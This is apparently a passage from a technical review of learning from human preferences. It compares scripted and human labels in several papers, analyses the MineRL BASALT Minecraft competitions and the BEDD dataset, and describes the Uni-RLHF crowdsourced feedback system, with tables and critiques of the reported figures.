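The *B-Pref* experiments include no human answers, so they can't show whether any of the six teachers resembles a person. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) collected human and scripted answers for the same kinds of tasks and found that the two often differed.

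Their starting point was that people probably don't judge a clip by adding up its steps. A fall or a turn in the right direction may decide the answer, and what happened earlier affects how a later moment looks. They therefore replaced the plain sum of rewards with

score of a clip = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

where H is the number of steps, the reward r for a step can depend on everything earlier in the clip, and its weight w can depend on the whole clip. If all the weights are 1 and each reward depends only on the current step, this is the standard model again. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, learns both parts from the comparisons.

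The researchers provided the human labels themselves. They drew random pairs of three-second clips from D4RL and robomimic, read a short instruction for each task and picked the better clip, or called the two equal. Each dataset had between 100 and 1,000 questions. They report that most datasets took no more than ten minutes, but some of these had 500 questions, which leaves at most 1.2 seconds for each. Either the counts or the times are wrong, or the labellers didn't watch whole clips.

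They describe disagreement with the scripted teacher as "quite high" on all tasks. In one AntMaze pair, the scripted teacher preferred the robot closer to the goal, although it had flipped over, while the person chose the one still on its feet. (The benchmark's own AntMaze reward is zero until the robot reaches the goal, so the scripted teacher here must have used some measure of distance.) In a Walker2d pair, the scripted teacher ignored that a robot was falling.

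Some of this disagreement comes from the instructions, which required labellers to mark down a fallen ant even if it was closer to the goal, and a Hopper that landed unsteadily even if it had travelled further. People who followed these instructions were bound to disagree with a teacher that only adds up reward. The examples therefore aren't evidence that people make mistakes, or that people without those instructions would have answered the same way. Kim and colleagues also didn't report how often two people agreed with each other, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the labellers' inconsistency.

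The source of the labels also affected which reward model did best. Kim's group trained three reward models on each set of labels: a standard model, one with memory but equal weights, and the Preference Transformer. They then ran the same offline RL algorithm with each model. Each row of the table averages results from four datasets, with eight runs per dataset. Scores for the mazes and the walking robots are on D4RL's scale, and scores for the arm are percentage success rates.

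| Tasks | Labels | Standard model | Model with memory | Preference Transformer | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant mazes | scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| Ant mazes | human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopper and Walker2d | scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| Hopper and Walker2d | human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | scripted | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 | 78.6 |
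| Robot arm | human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

On Hopper and Walker2d, a researcher using scripted labels would have chosen the model with memory, but with human labels the Preference Transformer was ahead by almost 13 points. Kim and colleagues conclude that tests with scripted teachers can be misleading and the field needs a new benchmark for preference-based RL.

The reversal is uncertain because most of it comes from Hopper, where scores varied widely between runs. On hopper-medium-expert, for example, the Preference Transformer scored 39.1 with scripted labels and 69.0 with human ones, but the standard deviations were 29 and 34. On average, it seems to do equally well in the ant mazes with both kinds of label, but human labels raised its score on one of the large-maze datasets from 23.1 to 42.4 and lowered it on the other from 44.5 to 19.6.

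Still, the two simpler models did worse with human labels on all three groups of tasks, which is reasonable evidence that people are harder to learn from than an error-free program. The main weakness is that the labellers knew robotics, RL and the tasks, and had designed the method. Kim's group argue that control tasks need expert feedback and that crowd workers can be careless, and they leave tests with crowd workers to future work.

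### Volunteers in 2025 and 2026

Cao and colleagues had five volunteers from outside the research team teach a simulated arm to open a window. Their method starts from a rough reward, such as the distance between the robot's hand and the object, and uses comparisons to learn a correction to it. The software could ask up to 400 questions, 20 at a time, over the first 200,000 steps of training. For each question, the volunteers saw two animations side by side and pressed an arrow key to answer. The researchers asked them to avoid ties.

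The software displayed each clip's true return above its animation, as a reference for difficult pairs. A real task would provide no such number, and displaying it should have pushed the volunteers towards the scripted answer. Yet Cao's group report that in ambiguous pairs most labellers preferred the clip with the lower return; a clip with a high return could still look clumsy or indirect.

This can happen because the reward formula combines only two measurements, how close the window is to its open position and how close the hand is to the handle. It has no term for smooth or direct movement, which the volunteers were judging, so a clumsy push scores as well as a neat one if the hand and window end up equally close at each step. The result is suggestive, but the evidence is thin. It comes from five people on one task, and Cao's group illustrate such a pair without saying how many there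 were or how many volunteers made the choice.

In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a smaller difference between people and simulated teachers. Their method, VOTP, starts with only ten labelled pairs of clips. A network trained on videos of everyday human activities measures how closely new clips resemble the labelled ones, and VOTP uses these measurements to guess the labels for thousands of other pairs.

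The comparison with human labels used Kim's existing labels on D4RL and new ones for four Meta-World robot-arm tasks, collected from four participants who don't work in robotics. Scores averaged 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones. The table also includes results from a separate test in which Luu's group trained the same offline RL algorithm with a reward of zero everywhere.

| Dataset | Zero reward | Scripted labels | Human labels |
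| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hopper-medium-expert | 53.6 | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 19.4 | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 100.7 | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| door-open | 59.6 | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| drawer-open | 61.0 | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| plate-slide | 38.4 | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| sweep-into | 46.6 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Average | 54.2 | 78.6 | 75.5 |

In the published table, the scripted rows for plate-slide and sweep-into are identical, including the spread between runs (57.6 ± 5.4), which looks like a copying error. The paper's main results also list 57.6 for sweep-into, but with a spread of 7.4, so the mistake probably affects only the spread and not the average of 78.6.

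The two Walker2d datasets account for the whole difference between the averages. Without them, human labels did very slightly better than scripted ones. Luu and colleagues call the drop on Walker2d slight, but on walker2d-medium-expert it was 17 points, and agents trained on human labels did worse than those trained on a reward of zero, which stay close to the recorded behaviour. On the other six datasets, human labels clearly beat the zero reward.

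The close match on Meta-World is weak evidence that people answer like a scripted teacher. If Luu's group used ten questions per dataset, as in their main experiments, the four participants gave only 40 answers in total, and the method estimated the rest. Ten questions are also too few to reveal a subtle difference in taste, because many random pairs have an obvious winner.

The comparison also leaves out hopper-medium-replay. Luu's group had used human labels for that dataset in their main experiments because scripted labels didn't work with any of the baseline methods, however many labels the group supplied. Kim's group, however, had found that all three of their reward models scored higher with scripted labels on the same dataset. The standard model scored 62.8 with scripted labels and 11.6 with human ones. Neither paper explains the discrepancy, but it suggests that the rest of the set-up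 can matter as much as whether a person or a script provides the labels.

### Which human errors a program can imitate

SimTeacher is best at simulating random slips. If a person presses the wrong key one time in ten, regardless of what the clips show, the Mistake teacher describes them well, and a researcher can set the rate to whatever seems realistic. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) cites earlier papers that put this rate at 5 to 38 per cent and disagreement between labellers at about 25 per cent.

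Disagreement rates differ from error rates. If two people make independent slips at a rate ε, they disagree when exactly one of them slips, which has probability 2ε(1 − ε). A disagreement rate of 25 per cent then implies a slip rate of about 15 per cent, and *B-Pref*'s slip rate of 10 per cent would lead to disagreement on 18 per cent of questions. But two careful people can also disagree because they want different things, without either making an error. Rajaram's group tested their own method by adding random errors to human-labelled datasets, at rates of up to 40 per cent. This measures robustness to slips, but it treats the original human answers as correct.

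SimTeacher can also simulate recency, at least in principle, because Myopic gives more weight to the end of a clip. But none of these studies tested whether its discount of 0.9 is realistic, and people may not favour the end. In the examples that Kim's group show from AntMaze, the learned weights rise at decisive moments, such as when the robot turns towards the goal or flips over, wherever these come in the clip. A discount can't reproduce this pattern, because it depends only on when something happens. However, the network learned the weights from the researchers' own answers, so they are only weak evidence about people in general.

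Judging by a different standard is a harder problem than making random slips, because random slips tend to cancel out as the number of answers grows. If ten people compare the flipped ant with the upright one and each slips 10 per cent of the time, the majority will almost certainly be right. But if all ten prefer an upright robot to a flipped one that is closer to the goal, more answers will only make the reward model more confident in that preference. Scoring the model against the hidden reward counts this as an error, even though the model has correctly learned the preference people expressed.

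A researcher could imitate this by giving the teacher its own reward function, such as one with a penalty for falling, and scoring the agent with the original one. SimTeacher uses the same reward for both. Using separate rewards would require somebody to know people's standard in advance and write it down, which human feedback is supposed to make unnecessary.

SimTeacher also bases each answer on the two clips alone, apart from the adaptive thresholds in Skip and Equal. The people who trained MacGlashan's virtual dog rated the same move differently depending on the dog's earlier behaviour. A program with fixed settings also can't tire or change its mind about what good walking looks like after an hour of watching. These studies can't show how much people differ from one another, because they had so few labellers: the researchers themselves in 2023, five volunteers in 2025 and four participants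 in 2026. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues compared scripted labels with those of a larger crowd.

A scripted teacher can only teach behaviour for which somebody has already written a reward. Kim's group used 300 human comparisons to teach Hopper to do a double backflip. SimTeacher couldn't have made those comparisons, because Hopper's usual reward has no term for backflips. The standard model failed to learn the double backflip, since a reward that depends only on the current step can't count rotations.

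## Minecraft tasks that have no reward function

If a task has no reward function, researchers have no hidden score to test the agent with. BASALT, the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks, consists of four such tasks in Minecraft, a video game in which players explore a world made of blocks and build things. Its organisers ran it as a competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2021 and 2022. People watched videos of the agents and decided which had done the task better.

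### Tasks and rules

The table summarises the second year's instructions, which *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reprints in full.

| Task | Starting point | Instructions | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FindCave | a plain | find a cave without digging down to one, and end the episode inside it | 3 minutes |
| MakeWaterfall | mountains, with a bucket of water and tools | build a beautiful waterfall, then take a scenic picture of it | 5 minutes |
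| CreateVillageAnimalPen | a village, with fences, gates and animal food | build a pen next to a house and put at least two animals of one kind in it, without harming the village | 5 minutes |
| BuildVillageHouse | a village, with building materials | build a house in the village's style in an appropriate place, without harming the village, then give a brief tour | 12 minutes |

Minecraft has no camera, so the "picture" is whatever the agent is facing when it ends the episode. A program could check some of these requirements, such as whether a pen contains two sheep, but a formula for a beautiful waterfall or the style of a village is much harder to write.

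The 2021 competition proposal by Shah, Wild and colleagues gives another reason for choosing Minecraft. Players pursue so many different goals in the game that an agent can infer little from the environment about which one to pursue, unlike in Hopper or many Atari games.

Entrants received human demonstrations of each task and a baseline agent trained by behavioural cloning. On MakeWaterfall, the baseline learned to walk up to waterfalls, presumably to photograph them, but rarely made one. Pouring the water makes up a tiny fraction of the demonstrated actions, so an agent can copy nearly all of those actions correctly and still fail the task.

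Teams could use almost any method, including hand-written code and extra human feedback, because developers outside a competition could do the same. The main restriction was that they could not take information from the game's internal state, even during training. For example, a team couldn't use that information to detect that the agent was in a village and reward it for being there. To catch cheating, the organisers retrained the top entries from the teams' own code, using up to four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback.

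### From judgements to scores

Scoring has four steps:

1. The organisers run every agent in the same set of Minecraft worlds and record videos.
2. A judge reads the task's instructions, watches two agents attempt it in the same world, and picks the better one or calls a draw.
3. A rating system called TrueSkill converts the judges' choices into a rating for each agent on each task.
4. The organisers normalise the ratings within each task and average them over the four tasks.

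TrueSkill, which Ralf Herbrich and colleagues published in 2006, resembles the Elo rating system used in chess but keeps two numbers for each player, an estimate of skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. When a judge prefers agent A to agent B, A's estimate rises and B's falls. A new agent's estimate changes a lot at first because its uncertainty is high, then changes less as results accumulate. In 2021, the organisers collected thousands of comparisons before the ranking was reasonably stable.

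The fourth step uses the formula

normalised score = (rating − μ) / max(σ, 1)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the agents' ratings on the task. The original plan was to divide by σ alone, so that no single task would dominate the average. But if all the agents perform about equally, σ is tiny, and dividing by it turns tiny differences into large ones. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that they therefore never divided by less than 1.

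On that year's house task, for example, the best score was 0.18 and the worst was −0.12. This gap of 0.30 is probably noise, because the uncertainty of a single agent's rating was typically about 0.7. The standard deviation of the house scores was only about 0.09, so dividing by it would have increased the gap to 3.3, which is larger than the competition's clearest win, by 2.6 on MakeWaterfall.

The rule also determined the winner. Recalculating the published scores without it puts the team obsidian first with 1.28 and KAIROS, the actual winner, fourth with 0.48. The rule was still sensible, because without it noise in the house ratings would have counted as much as real differences between waterfalls.

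### The 2021 results

About 300 people registered, and 10 teams submitted agents for all four tasks. The table lists the top four teams, the baseline and the lowest-placed team.

| Team | Average | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KAIROS | 0.67 | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| obsidian | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
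| mina | 0.05 | 0.80 | −0.71 | −0.08 | 0.18 |
| Baseline | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| PA-P | −0.49 | −0.36 | −0.76 | −0.79 | −0.05 |

*Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes how KAIROS combined learned parts with hand-written rules. People labelled about 82,000 images to train a network to recognise twelve kinds of scene, such as caves, water and animals. A second network learned from the demonstrations how to walk to a good location. The rules then determined what the agent did there. In FindCave, for example, the agent ended the episode whenever the first network classified the scene as a cave with high confidence. KAIROS also won a prize for the most human-like behaviour, which judges assessed by comparing the same kind of videos.

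Obsidian trained all four agents in essentially the same way, using only the demonstrations and an imitation algorithm called IQ-Learn. Its agents had a memory of recent steps, which helped with MakeWaterfall, where the agent learned to stay nearby after pouring the water and end the episode.

NotYourRL started from the method of Ibarz and colleagues, which combines demonstrations with a reward model trained on comparisons. The team ran out of time to collect human comparisons, so it generated them with three rules:

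- A clip from a human demonstration beats any clip from the agent.
- A clip from the agent beats one of random actions.
- A later clip beats an earlier one.

The reward model predicted these labels with over 80 per cent accuracy on all four tasks, but training on it didn't visibly improve the agent's behaviour, so the team submitted the agent trained by imitation alone. The reward model probably didn't help because the labelling rules were the same for every task. A model can predict the labels by recognising, say, how people move the camera, without learning anything about waterfalls or pens. High accuracy on held-out comparisons is weak evidence that a reward model is useful, especially if a program wrote the labels. The team expected real human feedback to work better, but didn't test this.

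Shah, Wang and colleagues were pleased that each of the top three teams did best on a different task and took this as a sign that the tasks require different abilities. If each rating has an uncertainty of 0.7 and the errors are independent, the difference between two ratings has an uncertainty of about 1. Obsidian led by 0.27 on FindCave and NotYourRL by 0.59 on the animal pen, so either lead could be due to chance. KAIROS's lead of 2.6 on MakeWaterfall is unlikely to be due to chance, but it also accounts for the team's overall win, because KAIROS averaged about zero on the other three tasks.

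The organisers acknowledge that the top three teams might finish in a different order if the judging were repeated, but they say a large gap separates those teams from the rest. By the same rough calculation, the difference between two teams' averages has an uncertainty of about 0.5, which is also the gap between third and fourth place.

None of the agents made much progress on the house task, so it didn't distinguish between them. Even on FindCave, the easiest task, the best agents succeeded far less often than people. The competition was supposed to promote learning from human feedback, but none of the top teams used feedback on their agents' behaviour during training. They relied on demonstrations, image labels and rules.

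### Low participation

BASALT received 271 submissions, compared with 1,190 for MineRL Diamond, which provided a reward. Only about five teams used their own method, and the rest modified the baseline. Shah, Wang and colleagues suspect that the submission system was too difficult to use and that even the easiest task was too hard for quick experiments.

They also blame the missing reward, since teams couldn't easily tell whether a change had improved their agent. A public leaderboard where volunteers compared videos was supposed to help, but it received too few votes, and its ranking was completely different from the final one. The difficulty is partly deliberate, because the benchmark prevents researchers from tuning on a hidden score the way the organisers' imaginary Alice did, and teams make slower progress without such tuning.

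For later editions, the organisers recommended more baselines, better tutorials, and either an accurate public leaderboard or none at all. In 2022 they added an introductory task, making a diamond shovel, which had a reward function, and submissions rose to 504. Milani and colleagues think this task explains part of the rise. The number of teams that did more than submit a baseline hardly changed, so they suspect most newcomers were less experienced.

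### The 2022 edition

The tasks stayed the same, but entrants could now start from VPT (Video PreTraining), a network that OpenAI had trained on Minecraft videos and that could already navigate the game world. The aim was to fine-tune it with human feedback. The new baseline was VPT fine-tuned on the demonstrations. According to *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), this baseline failed on the longer tasks because it could use only a short stretch of past observations, so it could not carry out long plans.

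The organisers also recorded two expert players and an agent that acted at random, so that judges could compare the entries with both extremes.

| Agent | Average | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better human player | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
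| voggite | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Baseline | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.38 | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 |
| Random | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

A rating depends on which other agents took part, so these scores are not comparable with those of 2021. KAIROS also entered a completely different method in the second year.

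GoUp, the winner, used VPT to walk around and trained other networks on labelled images to recognise caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. Once the agent had found the right place, it followed scripts, such as fixed sequences of actions for building a house's pillars, walls and doors. UniTeam's agent searched the demonstrations for the situation most similar to its own and copied what the player had done next. It searched again when the two situations became too different, or after 128 steps. Voggite improved the cloning baseline by giving more weight to rare but important actions, and hand-coded some consequences of those actions, such as walking forward less once building had started.

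KAIROS came closest to the competition's intent. Its new method fine-tuned VPT with demonstrations and people's comparisons of the agent's behaviour. KABasalt also aimed to learn a reward model from comparisons, but had trouble making reinforcement learning work with such a large network. Both scored slightly below the baseline. The differences are too small to show that comparisons did harm, but there is no sign that they helped. The organisers allowed four days on a single graphics card for all four tasks, which may have been part of the problem.

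GoUp won with task-specific code, which Shah, Wild and colleagues had hoped to discourage by scoring four tasks together. A high place on the leaderboard is therefore only weak evidence that a method of learning from people works. The tasks could still be hard to specify, since a script that builds one acceptable house is much easier to write than a reward function that can grade any house an agent might build.

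The organisers allowed any method, including scripts, and gave separate prizes for research. They say strict rules take a lot of work to enforce and have to be explained repeatedly, because the difference between allowed and forbidden methods is subtle. In 2021 they had hardly any questions about the rules, since any way of solving the task counted as progress. In 2022 the advisers who awarded the research prizes cast two votes for UniTeam, two for KABasalt, one for KAIROS and none for GoUp.

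### The BEDD dataset

After the second competition, the organisers turned BASALT into a benchmark that researchers could use at any time. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset, contains the training demonstrations and the judges' answers from 2022.

| Task | Demonstrations | Hours | Average length | Human comparisons | Draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
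| FindCave | 5,466 | 91 | 60 seconds | 722 | 28% |
| MakeWaterfall | 4,176 | 97 | 84 seconds | 682 | 31% |
| Animal pen | 2,708 | 89 | 119 seconds | 914 | 44% |
| House | 778 | 85 | 391 seconds | 731 | 44% |

The demonstrations total 361 hours and 26 million image-action pairs. (The 2022 retrospective gives over 600 hours, but 26 million steps at 20 a second is 361 hours.) Most came from 20 paid players. Milani and colleagues count any demonstration as successful if the player ended the episode instead of dying or running out of time, and 95 per cent meet this definition. One FindCave "success" lasts less than two seconds and is probably a misclick. In 67 other recordings the player found a cave but went on exploring.

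The evaluation data contain 3,049 comparisons by 65 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers needed a strong record on the site and had to pass a quiz about Minecraft. They also had to justify each choice in at least 100 characters, which helped the organisers find and discard 417 poor answers.

Judges also answered more specific questions, such as which player took the better picture. Their answers show that GoUp made waterfalls almost as reliably as the human players but was much worse at choosing a location and taking the picture.

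The release also includes videos of 17 agents, code for training and analysis, the judging website, and the seeds that generate the test worlds. A researcher can therefore have people compare a new agent with the existing ones without paying for the old comparisons again. The rules are stricter than in the competition. The agent may see only the screen, nobody may modify the environment, any simplification of the controls must apply to every method compared, and people must judge the final results.

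### Cost and repeatability of human judging

The 2021 proposal estimated that judging would cost about $100 per submission. The 2022 comparisons cost $14,849, or about $870 for each of the 17 agents, and took 273 hours of human time. On average, each agent appeared in about 360 comparisons. If a new agent needed as many, adding it to the BEDD leaderboard would cost roughly $1,750 and take about 32 hours of judging. A laboratory can afford this for a final result, but not for every experiment that leads to it.

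Two groups of judges won't give identical answers, but Shah, Wild and colleagues distinguish exact replication from reproducing a result. A second round of judging should produce similar scores, and more comparisons reduce the noise. The researchers regard human judging as an unavoidable evil, because any automatic measure would probably need a formal specification, which these tasks lack. Judges may also care about the wrong things, but the researchers argue that this matters little in a competition, where the entrants' task is to satisfy the judges.

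It is still uncertain how well the scores reproduce. In 2021, when a small group of contractors did the judging, 80 per cent of the answers were draws. In 2022, 28 to 44 per cent were draws, depending on the task. Milani and colleagues note that the switch to Mechanical Turk may account for the fall. The agents had also improved, so we can't tell from these two years how much the choice of judges matters.

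### Substitutes for human judges

BEDD suggests using automatic evaluation for quick feedback during development and human evaluation for the final test. One automatic approach is to have a model watch the videos. In *MCU* (2023), a framework for evaluating agents in Minecraft, GPT-4o writes criteria for a task, then scores frames from the agent's video against them. GPT-4o did worse when asked for a score without such criteria.

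Another approach is to replace the fuzzy instructions with exact conditions. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* when they tested an agent called Mirror on BASALT. Mirror's video model, trained on recordings of people playing, predicts what a good player would see next. A second network learns which keys and mouse movements produce the predicted change by trying them out in the game for five hours. Mirror needs neither a reward nor a record of the players' actions.

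Each agent attempted each task in 11 worlds, and the table gives success rates in per cent.

| Agent | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mirror | 82 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Mirror, trained on players' actions | 91 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| UniTeam | 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GoUp | 36 | 36 | 18 | 91 |
| People | 95 | 100 | 95 | 100 |

Mirror's result on FindCave is a large improvement. On MakeWaterfall it succeeded in four worlds out of 11, the same number as GoUp's scripts. None of the learned agents in the comparison, including four recent models that follow written instructions, completed a pen or a house. Ryu and colleagues believe Mirror is the first agent to make and photograph a waterfall through learned behaviour alone, but the 2021 retrospective describes obsidian's agent, which learned only from demonstrations, as doing the same.

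The exact conditions are easier to meet than the instructions. An agent passes MakeWaterfall if it pours the water and is facing the waterfall at the end, however ugly the result. Mirror also passes if it happens to be facing the waterfall when time runs out. On the house task, GoUp scored 91 per cent, close to the human 100 per cent, but the judges in 2022 gave it 1.11 and the two human players about 2.3. These results therefore can't substitute for a ranking on the BEDD leaderboard, which would require people to watch Mirror's videos.

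Other recent Minecraft benchmarks use exact conditions from the start. *MC-EvoBench* (2026) has 80 tasks, with conditions such as holding at least one oak log or four planks. A program can check these conditions instantly and get the same answer every time, but they could also serve as a reward function, which BASALT was designed to rule out.

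## A standardised dataset of crowdsourced feedback

BEDD lets researchers reuse people's judgements of finished agents. Yuan and colleagues wanted to make feedback for training agents reusable too, so that a laboratory could test a new way of learning from feedback without recruiting anybody. Their system, Uni-RLHF, has a website for collecting feedback, a set of answers from paid workers, and code for training agents on those answers. To build it, they had to standardise the questions, the instructions, the format of the answers and the rule for rejecting bad ones.

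### From a clip to a stored answer

A question passes through four components:

1. The query sampler picks the clips.
2. The annotation interface plays them next to a description of the task. Depending on the type of feedback, people click on an answer, drag items, draw boxes or mark a frame.
3. The translator converts the response into a standard record.
4. A shared database stores the record with the clips it refers to, so that many people can work at once.

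The sampler can pick clips at random, pick pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagree, favour the recent behaviour of an agent that is still learning, or follow a rule that the researcher writes. People can answer questions while the agent trains. In the experiment that taught a walker to do front flips, the software queued 20 new pairs every 10,000 steps and retrained the reward model after every 50 answers.

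Yuan and colleagues regard random questions as a competitive baseline, but in their own small test, agents scored higher with questions chosen by disagreement. They collected 100 new crowd answers with each sampler. On hopper-medium-replay, agents scored 42.8 with random questions and 63.3 with disagreement. On a medium-sized ant maze, the scores were 47.0 and 64.4. A third sampler, which picks pairs to which the reward model assigns nearly even odds, scored 62.69 ± 7.51 in the maze. The paper's main results list the same score and spread for 2,000 answers, so one of the two entries is probably a copying error.

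This test required new answers because each sampler selects different questions. A fixed dataset can support such a comparison only if the samplers choose from questions that somebody has already answered.

### Five types of record

Uni-RLHF defines a format for each of five types of feedback. The records below are invented examples in those formats.

| Type | What the annotator does | Sample record | Meaning |
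| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparative | picks the better of two clips | (clip 17, clip 42, (1, 0)) | clip 17 is better; a tie would be (0.5, 0.5) |
| Attribute | compares two clips on several qualities | (clip 17, clip 42, [(1, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1)]) | clip 17 is faster, the strides are equal, and the torso is higher in clip 42 |
| Evaluative | grades one clip | (clip 17, 2) | good, where 0 is bad and 1 is average |
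| Visual | marks the objects that matter | (clip 17, {(76, 90, 84, 110), (12, 60, 20, 75)}) | corners of the boxes around the player and a key |
| Keypoint | marks the decisive moments | (clip 17, {34, 121}) | the agent picks up a key at step 34 and opens a door at step 121 |

Comparative records train a reward model in the usual way, with the Bradley-Terry formula and cross-entropy loss.

A network trained on the attribute records first gives each clip a strength between 0 and 1 for every quality. A user then sets target strengths, and the software marks whichever clip is closer to them as preferred. If the target is 1.0 for speed and 0.5 for torso height, a clip with strengths of 0.8 and 0.5 is 0.2 away, while one with 0.9 and 0.9 is about 0.41 away, so the software picks the first clip although it is slower. These preferences are used to train a reward model that takes the target as an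 extra input, so the same records can be used for many goals.

Yuan's group tried this with a two-legged walker and five qualities: speed, stride, preference for one leg, torso height and "humanness". They asked five people to watch three clips made with humanness targets of 0.1, 0.6 and 1. All five correctly identified the most human-like clip, and four correctly identified the least human-like. Three clips are very few, but the test measures a quality that nobody has a formula for.

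For evaluative records, the reward model's predicted return for a clip, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, has to fall in the range for its grade. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, give the formula from earlier work on ratings:

probability of grade i is proportional to exp(−k (R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁))

R is the predicted return, Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁ are the boundaries of the grade, and k is a positive constant. If R lies between the boundaries, the product of the two brackets is negative, and this grade gets the highest probability. The Uni-RLHF paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which would make the correct grade the least likely. This is presumably a misprint, but the paper reports no experiment with ratings that would show whether the code has the same error.

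Visual and keypoint records give the policy extra information instead of a reward. Visual records provide a map of the important parts of the image, and keypoint records provide a prediction of the nearest key moment, which the agent treats as a subgoal. A detector outlines every object in an Atari frame beforehand, so the annotator only has to remove the irrelevant ones. Yuan's group tested keypoints on two of D4RL's ball mazes, where they raised TD3+BC's score from 59.5 to 131.7 on one and from 97.1 to 150.6 on the other. The agent still needs a reward from another source, so keypoints can only supplement comparisons.

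### Contents of the dataset

The paper lists 30 sets of answers. All but one contain comparisons.

| Tasks | Sets | Questions per set | Steps per clip | Length of clip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah | 9 | 2,000 | 200 | 4 seconds |
| Ant mazes | 6 | 2,000 | 200 | 4 seconds |
| Adroit hand | 6 | 2,000 | 50 | 3.3 seconds |
| Driving | 3 | 2,000 | 50 | 3.3 seconds |
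| Atari | 5 | 2,000 | 40 | 2 seconds |
| Walker, attribute feedback | 1 | 4,000 | 200 | 4 seconds |

That makes 62,000 questions. Counting both clips in each pair, they cover about 16 million steps, which fits the paper's figure of more than 15 million. The poster by Yuan and colleagues calls this "15 million annotation", though the figure refers to steps rather than answers. Playing every pair once, with the two clips side by side, would take 60 hours, or 36 minutes for each of 100 workers.

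The number of tasks also varies; the Uni-RLHF project page gives 32. More importantly, the list has no datasets for the expert versions of the three Adroit tasks, although the paper reports scores for crowd labels on them. It has none for the keypoint experiment either. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, accordingly say that Uni-RLHF describes five types of feedback but collects datasets for only two.

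### Workers and instructions

The group recruited about 100 paid workers aged 18 to 45, from many professions and with no experience of RL or robotics research. Each worker received a description of the task, rules for judging it, and five examples with the researchers' answers and explanations. For Atari, the researchers also asked workers to play the game for at least ten minutes.

Under the rules for Walker2d, a robot that is walking normally beats one that is about to fall or is walking on one leg, even if the second has gone further. If both are walking normally, the one that has travelled further wins. If neither is, the one that stays upright longer or gets further wins. Workers may call a pair equal if the rules don't settle it.

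On some tasks, the rules come close to restating the reward function. In Breakout, Enduro and Q*bert, workers are told to prefer the clip with the higher score. On two of the driving tasks, they should prefer a car that reaches its destination over one that doesn't, and staying on the road over a collision. Next, they should prefer a car whose average speed is more than 3 metres per second higher. They may call two cars equal if they spent about as long in the target lane and their speeds differ by less than 0.2 metres per second. A 50-step clip covers five seconds of simulated driving, so the distances the two cars travel would differ by less than one metre. That seems hard to judge by eye unless the interface displayed the speed.

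Crowd labels made under such rules mostly measure how well people follow the researchers' definition of good behaviour. This makes the dataset more consistent but less useful for finding out what untrained people would prefer.

### Filtering and the 98 per cent

During collection, the researchers mixed in a few questions that they had answered themselves. They discarded labels when accuracy on these questions fell below a threshold, and revised the task descriptions when they noticed common mistakes.

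Yuan's group tested the procedure on the left-turn driving task, for which experts labelled 300 clips. Five crowd workers then labelled 100 clips in each of three settings: with the description alone, with the five examples added, and with the filter as well. They report that each addition improved accuracy significantly, and that the full procedure reached 98 per cent agreement with the experts.

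This shows that ordinary people can apply explicit driving rules to short clips. The figure probably doesn't carry over to the rest of the dataset, because a left turn has unusually clear outcomes, such as a crash. Part of the improvement also comes from the filter itself, since removing people who disagree with the experts raises agreement among the remaining labels even if nobody becomes more careful. If the same five workers went through the three settings in order, practice could also explain some of the gain.

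The filter can't distinguish carelessness from a different opinion. Suppose the researchers use 20 check questions and require 16 correct answers. A worker who presses the wrong key one time in ten passes about 96 per cent of the time. Another worker watches every clip closely but thinks a hopping robot should get as far as possible, even if it lands badly. If five of the check questions require a choice between distance and stability, this worker gets 15 right and fails every time, despite answering consistently.

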